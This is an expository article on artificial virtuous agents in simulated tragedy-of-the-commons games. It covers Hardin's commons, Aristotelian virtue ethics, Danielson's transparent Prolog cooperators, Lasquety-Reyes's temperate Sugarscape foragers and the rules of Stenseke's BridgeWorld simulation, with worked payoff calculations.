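# Artificial virtuous agents in simulated tragedy-of-the-commons games: design, results and limits

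## Shared resources, virtues and simulated agents

Artificial virtuous agents are software agents whose actions depend on parameters or rewards that their designers named after virtues such as courage, generosity or temperance. Researchers have placed populations of them in simulated worlds where each agent gains by taking or by withholding help, but all do badly if every agent does so. The most developed case is BridgeWorld, a group of simulated islands that the Lund philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2022) introduced in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*. The work combines the economics of shared resources with an old account of good character.

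### The arithmetic of a commons

In a tragedy of the commons, each user gains by taking too much from a shared resource or contributing too little to it, and all end up worse off. The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) gave the standard illustration, a pasture open to all, in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. A herdsman who adds one more animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so his own part of it is only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals.

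Suppose ten users share a resource. An extra unit is worth 1 to whoever takes it and costs each of the ten, the taker included, 0.2. The taker nets 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. The group gains 1 and loses 10 × 0.2 = 2, so it is down by 1. If all ten take a unit, each ends at 1 − 2 = −1, when all could have stayed at 0 by holding back. Nor does it help a user to know that the others are already taking: with nine takers, the one who abstains stands at −1.8, and joining in raises that to −1. The advantage of taking is 0.8 in every case. In general, if a unit brings its taker *b* and costs each of *n* users *c*, the dilemma exists whenever *c* < *b* < *nc*. (Hardin's own figures, added up over all the herdsmen, roughly cancel out. A real loss needs total damage greater than the gain, which is why the cost here comes to 2.)

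Hardin did not expect conscience to solve the tragedy of the commons. He argued that society does not stop bank robbers just by appealing to their sense of responsibility, and that voluntary taxes would favour people without a conscience. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected, such as taxes, parking meters and fines. His worry about conscience also applies to virtuous agents, because a user who abstains in the example above leaves the resource in better condition for free riders, agents that benefit from others' cooperation without bearing its burden. Anyone who proposes good character as a remedy therefore has to show how restrained agents can get by among free riders. Hardin also wrote that parking meters keep shoppers "temperate" in their use of parking space, and the simulations raise the same question of whether conduct produced by an incentive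 deserves the name of a virtue.

### Three kinds of dilemma

A social dilemma is any game in which players who each choose what is better for themselves produce a worse result for the group. The tragedy of the commons is one kind, but researchers use the term for situations with quite different structures.

Hardin's pasture is a stock that gets depleted as people use it. LibreTexts' *Common Pool Resource Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the two defining features of common-pool resources: nobody can easily keep others out, and what one user consumes is no longer there for the rest, which economists call rivalry. In a fishery or a forest, what people take this year also affects how much is there next year, and a stock that falls too far may not recover.

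A public good, such as street lighting, needs contributions, and one person's enjoyment of it takes nothing from another's. In the usual laboratory version, players choose how many tokens to put into a pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot, and everyone receives an equal share regardless of what they put in. With ten players and a pot that doubles, a player who contributes one token gets 0.2 back and so loses 0.8, while the group gains 1. The commons game has the same numbers with the signs reversed, which helps explain why people confuse the two. Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *The Role of Rivalry*, complain that researchers often treat them alike, and they identify the degree of rivalry as the fundamental difference. When one boat in a fishery holds back, it leaves more fish for the others, but a person who declines to pay for a street lamp leaves no extra light for anybody.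 They built laboratory versions of both games with the same best joint outcome but different equilibria (states in which no player gains by changing only their own choice). An agent that does well in one game therefore won't necessarily do well in the other.

In the remaining structure, two agents meet with no shared resource, and one or both must choose whether to give something up to help the other. If the helper loses 1 point and the receiver gains 3, an agent does better by refusing in any single encounter. But over many meetings, two agents that always help each other each gain 2 points per exchange of favours, while two that always refuse gain nothing. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game of this type. Repetition matters because agents can respond to how others behaved earlier, or to what they have heard about them. *Economic Games*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science,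 reports a 2002 experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which players alternated between a public goods game and a game in which a good reputation was essential. Players stopped free riding in the public goods rounds to protect their reputations, and cooperation became stable without their characters having to improve.

BridgeWorld belongs mostly with these one-to-one choices, despite the paper's title. Stenseke points out that its agents never add to or take from a common pool; the shared damage builds up over many separate decisions to help or ignore someone.

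### The working parts of virtue ethics

Hardin's remedies change people's incentives. Virtue ethicists are interested in people who would hold back or help because of their character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003, revised 2026) opens with the example of someone who plainly needs help. A utilitarian points to the well-being that helping will produce, a deontologist to a moral rule that requires it, and a virtue ethicist to the fact that helping would be charitable or benevolent. All three may agree on the act, but they disagree about which notion is basic. The virtue ethicist holds that it is character.

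A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. A virtue is a disposition that covers what a person notices, feels and counts as a reason, as well as what the person does. Someone who deals honestly only for fear of being caught does not have the virtue of honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it reckless to credit anyone with a virtue on the strength of one act, or even a series of similar acts, without knowing the reasons behind them.

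The golden mean is Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between a deficiency and an excess. Courage lies between cowardice and recklessness, and generosity with money between stinginess and prodigality. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says the mean is "relative to us" and not simply the midpoint of a scale. If ten pounds of food is too much for a person and two pounds too little, a trainer does not automatically order six, which would be too little for the famous wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Virtue likewise requires feeling and acting at the right times, towards the right people, for the right motive and in the right way. A programmer who stores courage as a single number and treats the centre of the range as the virtue has therefore not modelled Aristotle's mean.

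Finding the mean in a particular case takes phronesis, or practical wisdom. The encyclopedia explains it by comparing a virtuous adult with a nice child. Both mean well, but the child often gets things wrong because he doesn't know what will benefit people or which features of a situation matter most. Without phronesis, the separate virtues can do harm, as when courage lets a desperado commit worse crimes than a timid man could. Designers of learning agents soon noticed that phronesis comes with experience.

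The virtues serve eudaimonia, usually translated as flourishing or happiness. Aristotle defined it as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life. That definition makes eudaimonia hard to measure. Most virtue ethicists hold that acting virtuously is part of flourishing, not just a way to increase some separate quantity such as wealth or pleasure. A simulation needs a number that its code can compute before anyone has decided which acts are virtuous, so it has to define eudaimonia without referring to virtue.

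Other philosophers start from moral exemplars, people whom we admire and want to resemble. Linda Zagzebski, the main defender of this view, holds that we pick out good people before we have any criteria of goodness, and that our notions of virtue grow from that first response. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) offered an "embryonic" formalisation in logic. Roughly, an agent treats another as an exemplar when the other's acts repeatedly cause it a positive emotion, and it then generalises from what the exemplar did. Stenseke replaces admiration with a score, so agents copy an exemplar's traits because it has been more successful at a goal they share.

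Aristotle also asked what separates a virtuous act from one that merely looks the same. A person can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or at someone else's prompting without being a grammarian, and virtue is harder still, because a well-made product is good whatever the state of its maker. For an act to count as done justly or temperately, the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book II, chapter 4) sets three conditions on the agent:

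1. The agent knows what it is doing.
2. The agent chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
3. The act comes from a firm and unchangeable character.

Aristotle gave little weight to knowledge here and nearly all of it to the other two conditions. A log of a program's behaviour is most useful for judging the third condition, since it can show whether a tendency is stable. It is much weaker evidence on the second, since two agents may give away the same food for different reasons, or for no reason at all.

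### Simulated agents and how they learn

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many simple agents follow local rules and the researcher observes the group outcome. The program gives each agent a starting state, such as some energy and a few trait values. It then repeats a cycle in which agents detect what is near them, act according to their rules and gain or lose energy, while the program records totals such as deaths or remaining food. Because many steps involve chance, researchers run the simulation several times and compare averages between conditions. Some models add reproduction, so that new agents inherit the traits of surviving ones. Selection can then spread a disposition through the population even if no individual agent learns.

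The rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does is its policy. A designer can fix the policy in advance or let it change through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error in which actions followed by reward become more likely. The agent finds itself in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a numerical reward *r* and arrives in a new state. Over many rounds the learning rule adjusts the policy π towards the one with the highest expected total reward:

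π* = argmax E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here *t* is the step number and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. With γ at 0.5, a reward of 3 two steps away is worth 0.75 now, so an agent offered 1 immediately would take it. With γ at 0.9, the later reward is worth 2.43 and the agent waits. A designer who wants something like temperance may partly achieve it by raising γ.

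The reward matters even more. Suppose ten learning agents with no memory of earlier rounds play the ten-user game above repeatedly, and each is rewarded with its own payoff. Taking brings an agent 0.8 more than abstaining, whatever the other nine do, so all of them become more likely to take until each loses 1 every round. If each agent is instead rewarded with the group's total payoff, the same agents with the same learning rule learn restraint, because taking a unit lowers that total by 1.

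A designer can therefore put a virtue either in the agent's policy, as a trait value that helps determine its actions, or in its reward, as a score for certain kinds of acts. This choice affects how much the agent has left to learn and how surprising its cooperation should be.

### Why virtue seemed hard to program

Rules and utility calculations are well suited to computers. A consequentialist program lists the available actions, estimates their results and performs the one with the highest utility. A deontological program finds the rule that fits the case and obeys it. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) suggests that this convenience may be one reason most working systems in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral behaviour into machines, follow one of these two patterns. *Machine Ethics* (2020) adds that scholars set virtue ethics aside because it judges agents, and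 they wanted a way to judge outcomes and actions. Govindarajulu and colleagues write that it had not been clear that any version of virtue ethics was rigorous enough for a machine to implement.

Virtue ethicists themselves had given grounds for this doubt. Aristotle wrote that particular cases of conduct "do not fall under any art or precept", and that agents must work out what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. In the twentieth century, his successors developed this remark into the thesis that ethics cannot be codified, meaning that no set of universal rules could both settle what is right in every case and be usable by a person without virtue. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse has replied that virtue ethics does yield rules, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is uncharitable". Her reply answers the complaint that the theory offers people no guidance, but it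 helps a programmer less, because the programmer still has to specify what makes an act uncharitable.

The same feature attracted other designers. If nobody can write the rules of good conduct in advance, a machine might learn it through practice, much as Aristotle thought people become builders by building and brave by doing brave acts. Stenseke recounts that several authors saw a similarity to neural networks, which learn patterns from examples without explicit rules, and to reinforcement learning. Most of the work that followed was conceptual. Don Howard and Ioan Muntean, for instance, proposed evolving populations of neural networks until one showed an optimal set of virtues, which Stenseke considers practically infeasible and lacking in crucial details. Learning by imitation has its own problems, since people disagree about who the moral exemplars are, and an imitator may copy their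 faults. It could also be circular if virtues are just the traits that virtuous exemplars have.

Stenseke's solution is to fix the end top-down, as a reward that stands in for eudaimonia, and to let the agents' traits adjust bottom-up through experience. Much then depends on the reward. Aristotle observed that playing the lyre produces both good and bad players, which is why people need teachers. In a simulation, a reward written by the designer guides learning in place of a teacher.

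## Two early models: Danielson's conditional cooperators and Lasquety-Reyes's temperate foragers

Before Stenseke built BridgeWorld, two other philosophers had written programs whose agents have a moral disposition. Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality: Virtuous Robots for Virtual Games* (1992), built "moral robots" that did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of simple games. Jeremiah Lasquety-Reyes, in *Towards Computer Simulations of Virtue Ethics* (2019), gave simulated foragers a form of temperance. These foragers have hunger, cravings and memories, whereas Danielson's players have only a rule for dealing with one another, but the foragers do each other very little good or harm.

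### Players that read each other

Danielson started from the work of David Gauthier, who defended a form of contractarianism, the view that moral rules are terms that rational, self-interested people would agree to. Such an agreement is of little use unless people keep it even when they could gain by breaking it, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why they might not. In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, an article on Danielson's book, the legal philosopher Lothar Philipps (1994) uses a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the defector gets 3. Defecting therefore brings one extra point whatever the other player does.

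Tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, does well when the same two players meet repeatedly. Danielson did not count it as moral, because it gives up a point now only to earn more later. Stenseke quotes him as saying that morality requires agents to limit their own actions to secure "benefits shared with others". The test case for this definition is a single encounter, where cooperating can't lead to later gains. The definition doesn't depend on why an agent constrains itself, so a fixed line of code can satisfy it.

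In an ordinary single encounter, a player that constrains itself loses to one that doesn't. Danielson let the players see how the others decide. Each player is a program in the logic language Prolog, which other programs can read and run before they move. Gauthier had called this transparency. People have it only in part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes them as at least "translucent", since we often predict correctly what others will do.

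A player can now test how its opponent's program would respond to cooperation and to defection. Unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors act the same way in both cases. Gauthier's candidate for the rational and moral player, the conditional cooperator, tests only the response to cooperation. It cooperates if the opponent would cooperate in return, and otherwise defects. Danielson's own candidate, the reciprocal cooperator, tests both responses. It cooperates only if the opponent would return cooperation and punish defection, so it exploits opponents that would cooperate regardless.

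With Philipps's points, the four types score as follows when each meets every type once, including a copy of itself.

| Player | Against unconditional cooperator | Against defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
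| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Both kinds of discriminating cooperator beat the defector, as Danielson wanted. The reciprocal cooperator outscores Gauthier's player only because it takes a point from the unconditional cooperator, so the two would tie if there were no unconditional cooperators.

The table does not show a technical problem with conditional players. Each must know what its opponent would do before it can move, so two of them may wait for each other in an endless loop. Some pairings have no consistent outcome, such as a player that always copies its opponent facing one that always does the opposite. Danielson had to build approximations of both cooperators that could recognise their own copies as safe partners. Even then, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his conditional cooperator cannot play coherently against every possible program. Philipps thinks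 the problem comes from the situation rather than the programming, because two reciprocal cooperators have good reason to distrust each other when each would exploit an unconditional cooperator. He suggests a default rule under which players with the same strategy cooperate when that strategy leaves them undecided, and he credits Danielson with a narrower version of it.

Transparency also changes the game by letting your program respond to mine. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, my move has no effect on yours, which is why defection is the better choice. With transparency, defecting against a conditional cooperator loses me its cooperation. Danielson therefore showed that a constrained disposition can benefit a player when others can see it, which is weaker than showing that a rational player should cooperate when dispositions are hidden.

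### The charge of being a moral monster

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster", and Danielson devoted a chapter to the charge. Philipps reports that Danielson defended the reciprocal cooperator on evolutionary grounds. Conditional cooperators treat unconditional cooperators well, and defectors survive by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, so a society of conditional cooperators can end up sustaining defectors.

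The effect can be calculated using Philipps's points. Suppose players meet at random in a population where 60 per cent cooperate unconditionally, 30 per cent cooperate conditionally and 10 per cent defect. A defector then averages 2.2 points per meeting and a conditional cooperator 1.9, so the defectors should spread. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, they average 2.5 points and the defectors still average 2.2. Reciprocal cooperators never do worse than defectors in such a mixture, because they earn as much as defectors against everyone else and one point more against each other. Conditional cooperators also earn that extra point against each other, but they earn one point less than defectors against unconditional cooperators, so they do better than defectors only where they outnumber the unconditional cooperators.

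This lowers the unconditional cooperators' score from 1.8 points to 1.2. Gauthier compared the policy to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Philipps likens it to getting rid of careless people so that profiteers have nobody to cheat. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality fails here. He also doubts that exploitation is the more rational policy, because trust saves costs that the matrix leaves out. His example, taken from Max Weber, is the American department store, which sold at fixed low prices and spared its customers the time and trouble of bargaining.

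Danielson also ran tournaments of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Philipps shows that Chicken fits some shared goods better than the prisoner's dilemma does. For example, two farmers behind a dike both lose everything if neither repairs it before a storm, but each would rather leave the work to the other. In such a game, a player does well to act like a bully, defecting against those who will cooperate and giving in to those who won't. A disposition that works in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore do badly in Chicken.

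Philipps warns that results from two-player tournaments might be completely different with many players, especially anonymous ones, since free riders can attach themselves to a cooperative group. Danielson's players protect themselves by choosing whom to cooperate with, but a herdsman on Hardin's pasture cannot, because the grass he spares is available to everyone, including the herdsmen he would like to punish.

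In a later encyclopedia entry, also called *Artificial Morality*, Danielson wrote that researchers in early work such as his 1992 book had expected ethics to solve problems that are impossible according to game theory, and that later researchers had lowered those expectations. He listed as a common result of the field that reciprocity and fairness gained weight while altruism lost it. In *Competition among cooperators* (2002), he noted that a wide variety of reciprocal strategies can pass an evolutionary test, so survival alone isn't enough to identify the moral one.

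### A justice score that feeds on itself

Lasquety-Reyes called Danielson the first notable pioneer of computer simulation in ethics, but he wanted a broader kind of model because games need at least two players, and a person also needs virtues when alone, for instance when eating. He saw a natural fit between virtue ethics and agent-based modelling because a person's qualities and a simulated agent's variables both lead to repeated behaviour of a certain kind. He described a "simple way" and a "complex way" to use this similarity.

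The simple way to model a virtue is as a single number. His example is an agent with a justice score of 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Whenever the agent trades, the program draws a random whole number. If the draw is equal to or above the score, the agent cheats and its score falls by 1. If the draw is lower, the agent deals honestly and its score rises by 1. With draws of 40, 88, 12 and 63, the agent deals honestly, cheats, then deals honestly twice, and its score goes from 75 to 76, 75, 76 and 77.

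Lasquety-Reyes liked this mechanism because it treats virtue as a likelihood. A just person usually acts justly but may lapse. The change of 1 per act represents Aristotle's idea that practice forms character.

Together, however, these features make the score unstable. The printed Python code draws a number from 1 to 101, so an agent with score *J* deals honestly with probability (*J* − 1)/101. The average change in score per trade is the chance of honesty minus the chance of cheating, or (2*J* − 103)/101. This change is positive when *J* is above 51.5 and negative when it is below, and its size grows with the distance from that point. Honest agents therefore become more honest at an increasing rate, and cheats become less honest in the same way.

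The code also sets no limits on the score. An agent that reaches 102 can never cheat again, and one that falls to 1 always cheats. Given enough trades, every agent ends up at one extreme or the other. The chance that it ends up honest equals the chance that 100 tosses of a fair coin give at most *J* − 2 heads.

| Starting score | Chance of honesty in the next trade | Average change per trade | Chance of ending at the honest extreme |
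|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24% | −0.52 | almost 0 |
| 40 | 39% | −0.23 | about 1% |
| 50 | 49% | −0.03 | about 38% |
| 60 | 58% | +0.17 | about 96% |
| 75 | 73% | +0.47 | almost 100% |

The agent in the example is therefore almost certain to become incorruptible, at which point the occasional lapses that made the model attractive stop. Keeping the score between 0 and 100 would allow rare lapses at the top of the range, but the score would still drift. When an agent's score is near the middle, a few random draws permanently decide its character.

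Lasquety-Reyes intended some self-reinforcement, since habits strengthen with use. But nothing else affects the score, which changes in the same way whether cheating made the agent rich or ruined its partner. He left the programmer to decide what cheating does. In BridgeWorld, Stenseke also stores each virtue as a single number, but the outcome of the act determines how that number changes.

Lasquety-Reyes also offered a version of the simple approach that treats virtue as a skill. A mathematical curve represents a situation, and its low points represent good responses. The agent moves downhill from its starting point, and its virtue score sets how many steps it can take on each attempt. If a low point is 100 steps away, an agent with a justice score of 75 reaches it on the second attempt, because it resumes from where it stopped. The programmer can make situations harder by drawing deeper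 curves, or let several virtues contribute steps. The scheme is flexible, but the programmer decides in advance what counts as a good response by drawing the curve.

### Temperance on the Sugarscape

Neither version satisfied Lasquety-Reyes. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas had compared reason's rule over the appetites to a monarch's rule over subjects, who usually obey but have minds of their own and may rebel. A single number gives the agent no separate part that could resist reason. Lasquety-Reyes therefore preferred a complex way, in which virtue results from several parts of an agent that can conflict with each other. He took the parts from PECS (physical conditions, emotional state, cognitive capabilities and social status), a framework by Bernd Schmidt and Christoph Urban. By his account, nobody had taken PECS beyond the conceptual stage.

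He adapted his simulated world from Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996. In its basic form, agents live on a grid whose cells hold different amounts of sugar. Each agent starts with a store of sugar and burns a fixed amount every turn. It can see only a few cells away, moves to collect more sugar, and dies if its store runs out. Sugar grows back in harvested cells at a set rate.

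Agents cannot overeat in this world, since each burns the same amount however much it has collected. Lasquety-Reyes replaced the store with a health value that falls every turn, and had agents immediately eat whatever a patch contains. One unit of food adds 1 to health, two units add 2, and three units, which count as overeating, subtract 1. He also added a social rule against eating more than one unit at a time. Any agent that sees another break the rule punishes the offender.

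When an agent sees food, it adds up four scores and goes after the food only if the total is above zero.

- The physical score measures hunger. It runs from 0 at a health of 10 or more to 3 when health is very low.
- The emotional score measures craving and equals the amount of food. For three units, it drops by 1 each time such a meal has made the agent ill.
- The cognitive score holds the lessons of experience. Good meals raise it, while illness and punishment lower it.
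- The social score is 1 for a single unit of food. For larger amounts it is minus the number of past punishments. The program multiplies it by a "social pressure" value that grows by about 0.2 with every meal eaten in company.

Lasquety-Reyes works through the case of an agent that keeps finding three units of food.

| Encounter | Physical | Emotional | Cognitive | Social | Total | What the agent does |
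|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Eats, falls ill, receives punishment |
| Second | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | Eats again, with the same results |
| Third | 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 | −2 | Leaves the food |

By the second encounter, the agent has already learned that the food is bad for it and that others disapprove, but illness has made it hungrier. Hunger and craving outweigh the lesson, so it eats the food anyway. Lasquety-Reyes compares it to a smoker with lung trouble who keeps smoking against the advice of doctors and family. The justice score also produces lapses, but through a random draw, whereas this lapse has a cause that an observer can find in the agent's condition.

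Two units of food create a different conflict because they are both the healthiest meal in the model and a forbidden one. An agent that has been punished three times and has had a good deal of social pressure scores 2 + 2 + 0 − 6 = −2 and leaves the food. A hungrier agent that once ate unseen and has had less company scores 3 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 4 and eats. The decision rule does not check whether anyone is watching at that moment, so a well-trained agent leaves the food even when it is alone, which looks more like an absorbed norm than fear of being caught.

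### What the foragers learned

Lasquety-Reyes ran the program for fifty steps with five agents and ten food patches on a five-by-five grid, and published one agent's complete meal record. The agent ate three units only in its second and third meals, and two units in its first, sixth and seventh. From the eighth meal onward it ate only single units, and he concluded that it had learned temperance.

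Lasquety-Reyes then enlarged the grid to ten by ten, so that agents met less often. One agent ate two units several times with nobody nearby to punish it. Disapproval began to affect its social score by the fifth such meal, but by then its good experiences outweighed the punishments and it kept eating two units. He reads this as an example of how much early upbringing matters. He adds that the social score might eventually catch up, but that this would take a long time.

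These are single life histories from a program that generates a new random world each time. Lasquety-Reyes calls the simulation a proof of concept, and it shows that the mechanism can produce both outcomes. He gives no averages over repeated runs and no count of how many agents became temperate, and he did not measure how much the frequency of each outcome depends on values such as the 0.2 for social pressure.

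Lasquety-Reyes also left open whether the stubborn agent lacks virtue, since it is doing what is best for its health. Other agents in the model have little reason to complain. In arguing for temperance, he mentions that someone who takes too much when food is scarce can make others starve, but the runs do not include that harm. He supposes that the rule against second helpings survives as a custom from an earlier famine. An agent comes to count two units as "bad for the community" only because others punish eating them. Eating does empty a patch until it regrows, so the foragers compete to some extent, but he reports no effect of one agent's excess on another's health. If all agents learned to refuse the two-unit patches, that food would go uneaten. The whole group might therefore be healthier without the rule, whereas in a tragedy of the commons restraint benefits the group.

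A distinction in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* also complicates his reason for preferring the complex way. A person who feels bad cravings and resists them has self-control, while a temperate person does not have such cravings. The agent that leaves the three units at its third encounter still has an emotional score of 1 in favour of eating them, and its hunger also favours eating, so by Aristotle's standard it is self-controlled rather than temperate. The model could represent full temperance, since a third illness would reduce the craving to zero, but in the worked example the agent stops eating before that happens. Inner conflict therefore seems more useful for modelling how someone acquires a virtue than for modelling the virtue once acquired. That is still an advantage over the justice score, which cannot distinguish a person who struggles from one who doesn't.

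### Which implementation came first

In 2022 Stenseke wrote that BridgeWorld's agents were, "as far as we know", the first computational implementation of artificial moral agents to focus solely on virtue ethics. "Solely" excludes hybrids, such as a 2016 system for automated vehicles that combined costs and rules with an idea of the vehicle's social role, but it does not obviously exclude the temperate foragers. Lasquety-Reyes published his article, with a link to working Python code, on 26 September 2019, almost three years earlier. He too had written that no agent-based model of virtue ethics yet existed. Stenseke probably did not know of the work, since his reference list does not include Lasquety-Reyes.

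Other candidates are weaker. Danielson's subtitle includes "virtuous robots", but his moral theory is based on the social contract, and his players have no character beyond a rule of play. Govindarajulu and colleagues presented their logic of learning from exemplars in January 2019, some months before Lasquety-Reyes, but they did not simulate a population of agents that used it.

Of these, Lasquety-Reyes has the best claim to having built the first running simulation based on virtue ethics alone. Stenseke's claim to be first holds in a narrower sense. He aimed to design moral machines, while Lasquety-Reyes wanted a tool for studying an ethical theory about people. Stenseke also combined several virtues with a reward that stands for eudaimonia and with learning from exemplars, none of which the foragers have. His agents can also choose whether to save one another from drowning or starvation.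 The field was small enough for such an oversight to happen. In *Computer Simulations of Ethics* (2023), four years after his first article, Lasquety-Reyes could still find only a few works that explicitly connected ethics with agent-based modelling.

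## BridgeWorld: how the world and its agents work

The design behind BridgeWorld came a year before the simulation. In *Artificial virtuous agents*, Stenseke (2021) proposed that engineers treat the parts of virtue ethics as functions for software components to perform, and stop trying to reproduce human reason, autonomy or consciousness. The paper describes no running system, but nearly every idea in BridgeWorld comes from it.

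In this framework, a virtue is whatever turns a situation into an action. The simplest version is a perceptron, a neural network with a single unit. It multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w*, adds a constant *b*, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. An output of 1 might mean "save" and 0 "don't save". Feedback changes the weight, so an agent that acts too readily can become more cautious. A designer can use a larger network for an agent that needs more than two possible actions.

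Stenseke models eudaimonia as a reward with two parts. The e-type is the kind of good an agent pursues, and the e-value is the amount of it the agent has gained. He leaves the choice of e-type to the designer, since a care robot and a self-driving car do different work. In one of his examples, an agent seeks praise and avoids blame. Another uses a resource such as food, where a selfish e-type rewards an agent for having it and a selfless one rewards an agent for giving it away. He models phronesis as learning. If an act raises the e-value, the system strengthens the virtue that produced the act, and if the e-value falls, it weakens that virtue.

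### A day on the islands

A hundred agents live on a central island where nothing grows. Four bridges lead from it to four other islands, and food grows on one of these at a time. Stenseke ran the world for 1,000 days with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Energy reserve at the start | 5 |
| Maximum reserve | 10 |
| Energy from one visit to the food | 1.25 |
| Energy eaten each day | 1 |
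| Days before the food moves | 4 |
| Chance of falling on the way out | 0.1 |
| Begging threshold | 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 |
| Chance that a newborn is a mutant | 0.05 |

He adjusted the falling chance and the food value until starvation and drowning were about equally dangerous. Each day runs as follows.

1. Agents that do not know where the food is ask one other agent, picked at random. They skip this step when the food has just moved.
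2. Every agent crosses a bridge. Agents that know where the food is go there, and the others pick an island at random.
3. An agent that falls into the water calls to those that crossed the same bridge that day. They answer one at a time, in random order, until one attempts a rescue or all have refused.
4. Agents on the food island collect their 1.25 units.
5. Everyone walks home, this time without any risk of falling.
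6. Hungry agents may beg one randomly chosen agent for food.
7. Every agent eats 1 unit. An agent with less than 1 unit starves.
8. In some of the runs, agents copy the virtues of a more successful agent.
9. Newborn agents replace the dead, which keeps the population at 100.

An agent that never finds food eats five times and starves on the sixth day. An agent that guesses blindly finds food a quarter of the time, so it loses an average of 0.69 units a day (1.25/4 − 1 = −0.69), while one that knows the way to the food gains 0.25 units a day.

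Information therefore matters a great deal. To estimate how much from the rules, the table below tracks the population over the four days between two moves of the food. It leaves out falls and assumes that every agent who doesn't know the food's location asks for it, that all questions on a given morning happen at once, and that a lie always points to a wrong island.

| What agents do | Finding food on day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Average energy change per day |
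|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the food once found, but never ask | 25% | 44% | 58% | 68% | −0.39 |
| Ask, and hear the truth from anyone who knows | 25% | 58% | 87% | 99% | −0.16 |
| Ask, and hear only lies | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −0.69 |
| All know the location from day 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | +0.02 |

When all agents lie, memory gives no benefit, and the population does no better than agents who guess blindly. When all agents are honest, each is better off by about half a unit per day, but they still eat slightly more than they collect. If newborns also start with 5 units, as seems likely, the population lives partly on the reserves they bring.

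### Three requests and three virtues

The agents' moral behaviour consists of responding to requests for directions, rescue and food. Stenseke summarises the payoffs in a matrix, where F stands for food and D for the danger of drowning.

| Request | Answer | Effect on the asking agent | Effect on the deciding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the food? | Lie | −F | 0 |
| Where is the food? | Tell | +F | 0 |
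| Help, I am drowning | Ignore | −D | 0 |
| Help, I am drowning | Help | +D | −D |
| Please give me food | Ignore | −F | 0 |
| Please give me food | Give | +F | −F |

D is defined as the likelihood of drowning, but the signs make sense only if a plus means more safety. The deciding agent never gains directly from any of its answers.

An agent's responses depend on its values for honesty, generosity and courage, which each range from −1 (deficiency) to +1 (excess). An agent with honesty above zero tells the truth if it knows where the food is, and one with honesty below zero lies whether or not it knows. An agent with generosity above zero gives 1.25 units to a beggar, and one with generosity below zero refuses.

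Courage works differently because the program compares it with the strength of the current. For each fallen agent, the program draws a stream level between −1 and +1, and a bystander attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than that level. The program then draws a second number from the same range, and both agents live if this number is above the stream level or drown if it is not. A rescue always succeeds at a stream level of −1, succeeds half the time at 0 and always fails at +1.

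These rules imply a best value for courage. If every number in the range is equally likely, a rescue at stream level *s* succeeds with probability (1 − *s*)/2. Success saves one life, and failure costs one, since the fallen agent would have died anyway. The expected gain in lives is therefore

(1 − *s*)/2 − (1 + *s*)/2 = −*s*

so a rescue helps the group on average when the stream level is below zero and harms it when the level is above. If everyone on the bridge has courage *c*, the average gain over all stream levels is (1 − *c*²)/4 lives per fall. That comes to 0.25 at the midpoint and to nothing at either end. A population of complete cowards and a population of complete daredevils lose the same number of lives to the water. The daredevils save half of those who fall and lose a rescuer for every other one.

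BridgeWorld thus has a golden mean for courage, and it lies at zero because the second draw favours neither success nor failure. If the agents were stronger swimmers, high second draws would be more common and the best value would be higher. This fits Aristotle's point that the mean depends on the person, although the range from −1 to +1 might suggest that it is always the midpoint.

A mixed group does much worse than its average courage would suggest. The call for help passes from agent to agent until someone tries, so the outcome tends to depend on the boldest agent on the bridge. On the first day, with random virtues and about 25 agents on each bridge, about 96 per cent of falls lead to a rescue attempt. Half of the fallen agents survive, but nearly as many rescuers drown, so the net gain is only about 0.04 lives per fall.

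Generosity has no comparable mean. The giving rule ignores how much food either agent has. An agent with 9 units can easily spare 1.25, but an agent with 2 units is left with 0.75 and starves when it is time to eat. Both give if their generosity is above zero. A value of 0.05 has the same effect on giving as a value of 1, but a higher value takes longer for learning to reverse. Aristotle's generous person gives the right amount to the right people at the right time, and this agent can't make any of those distinctions.

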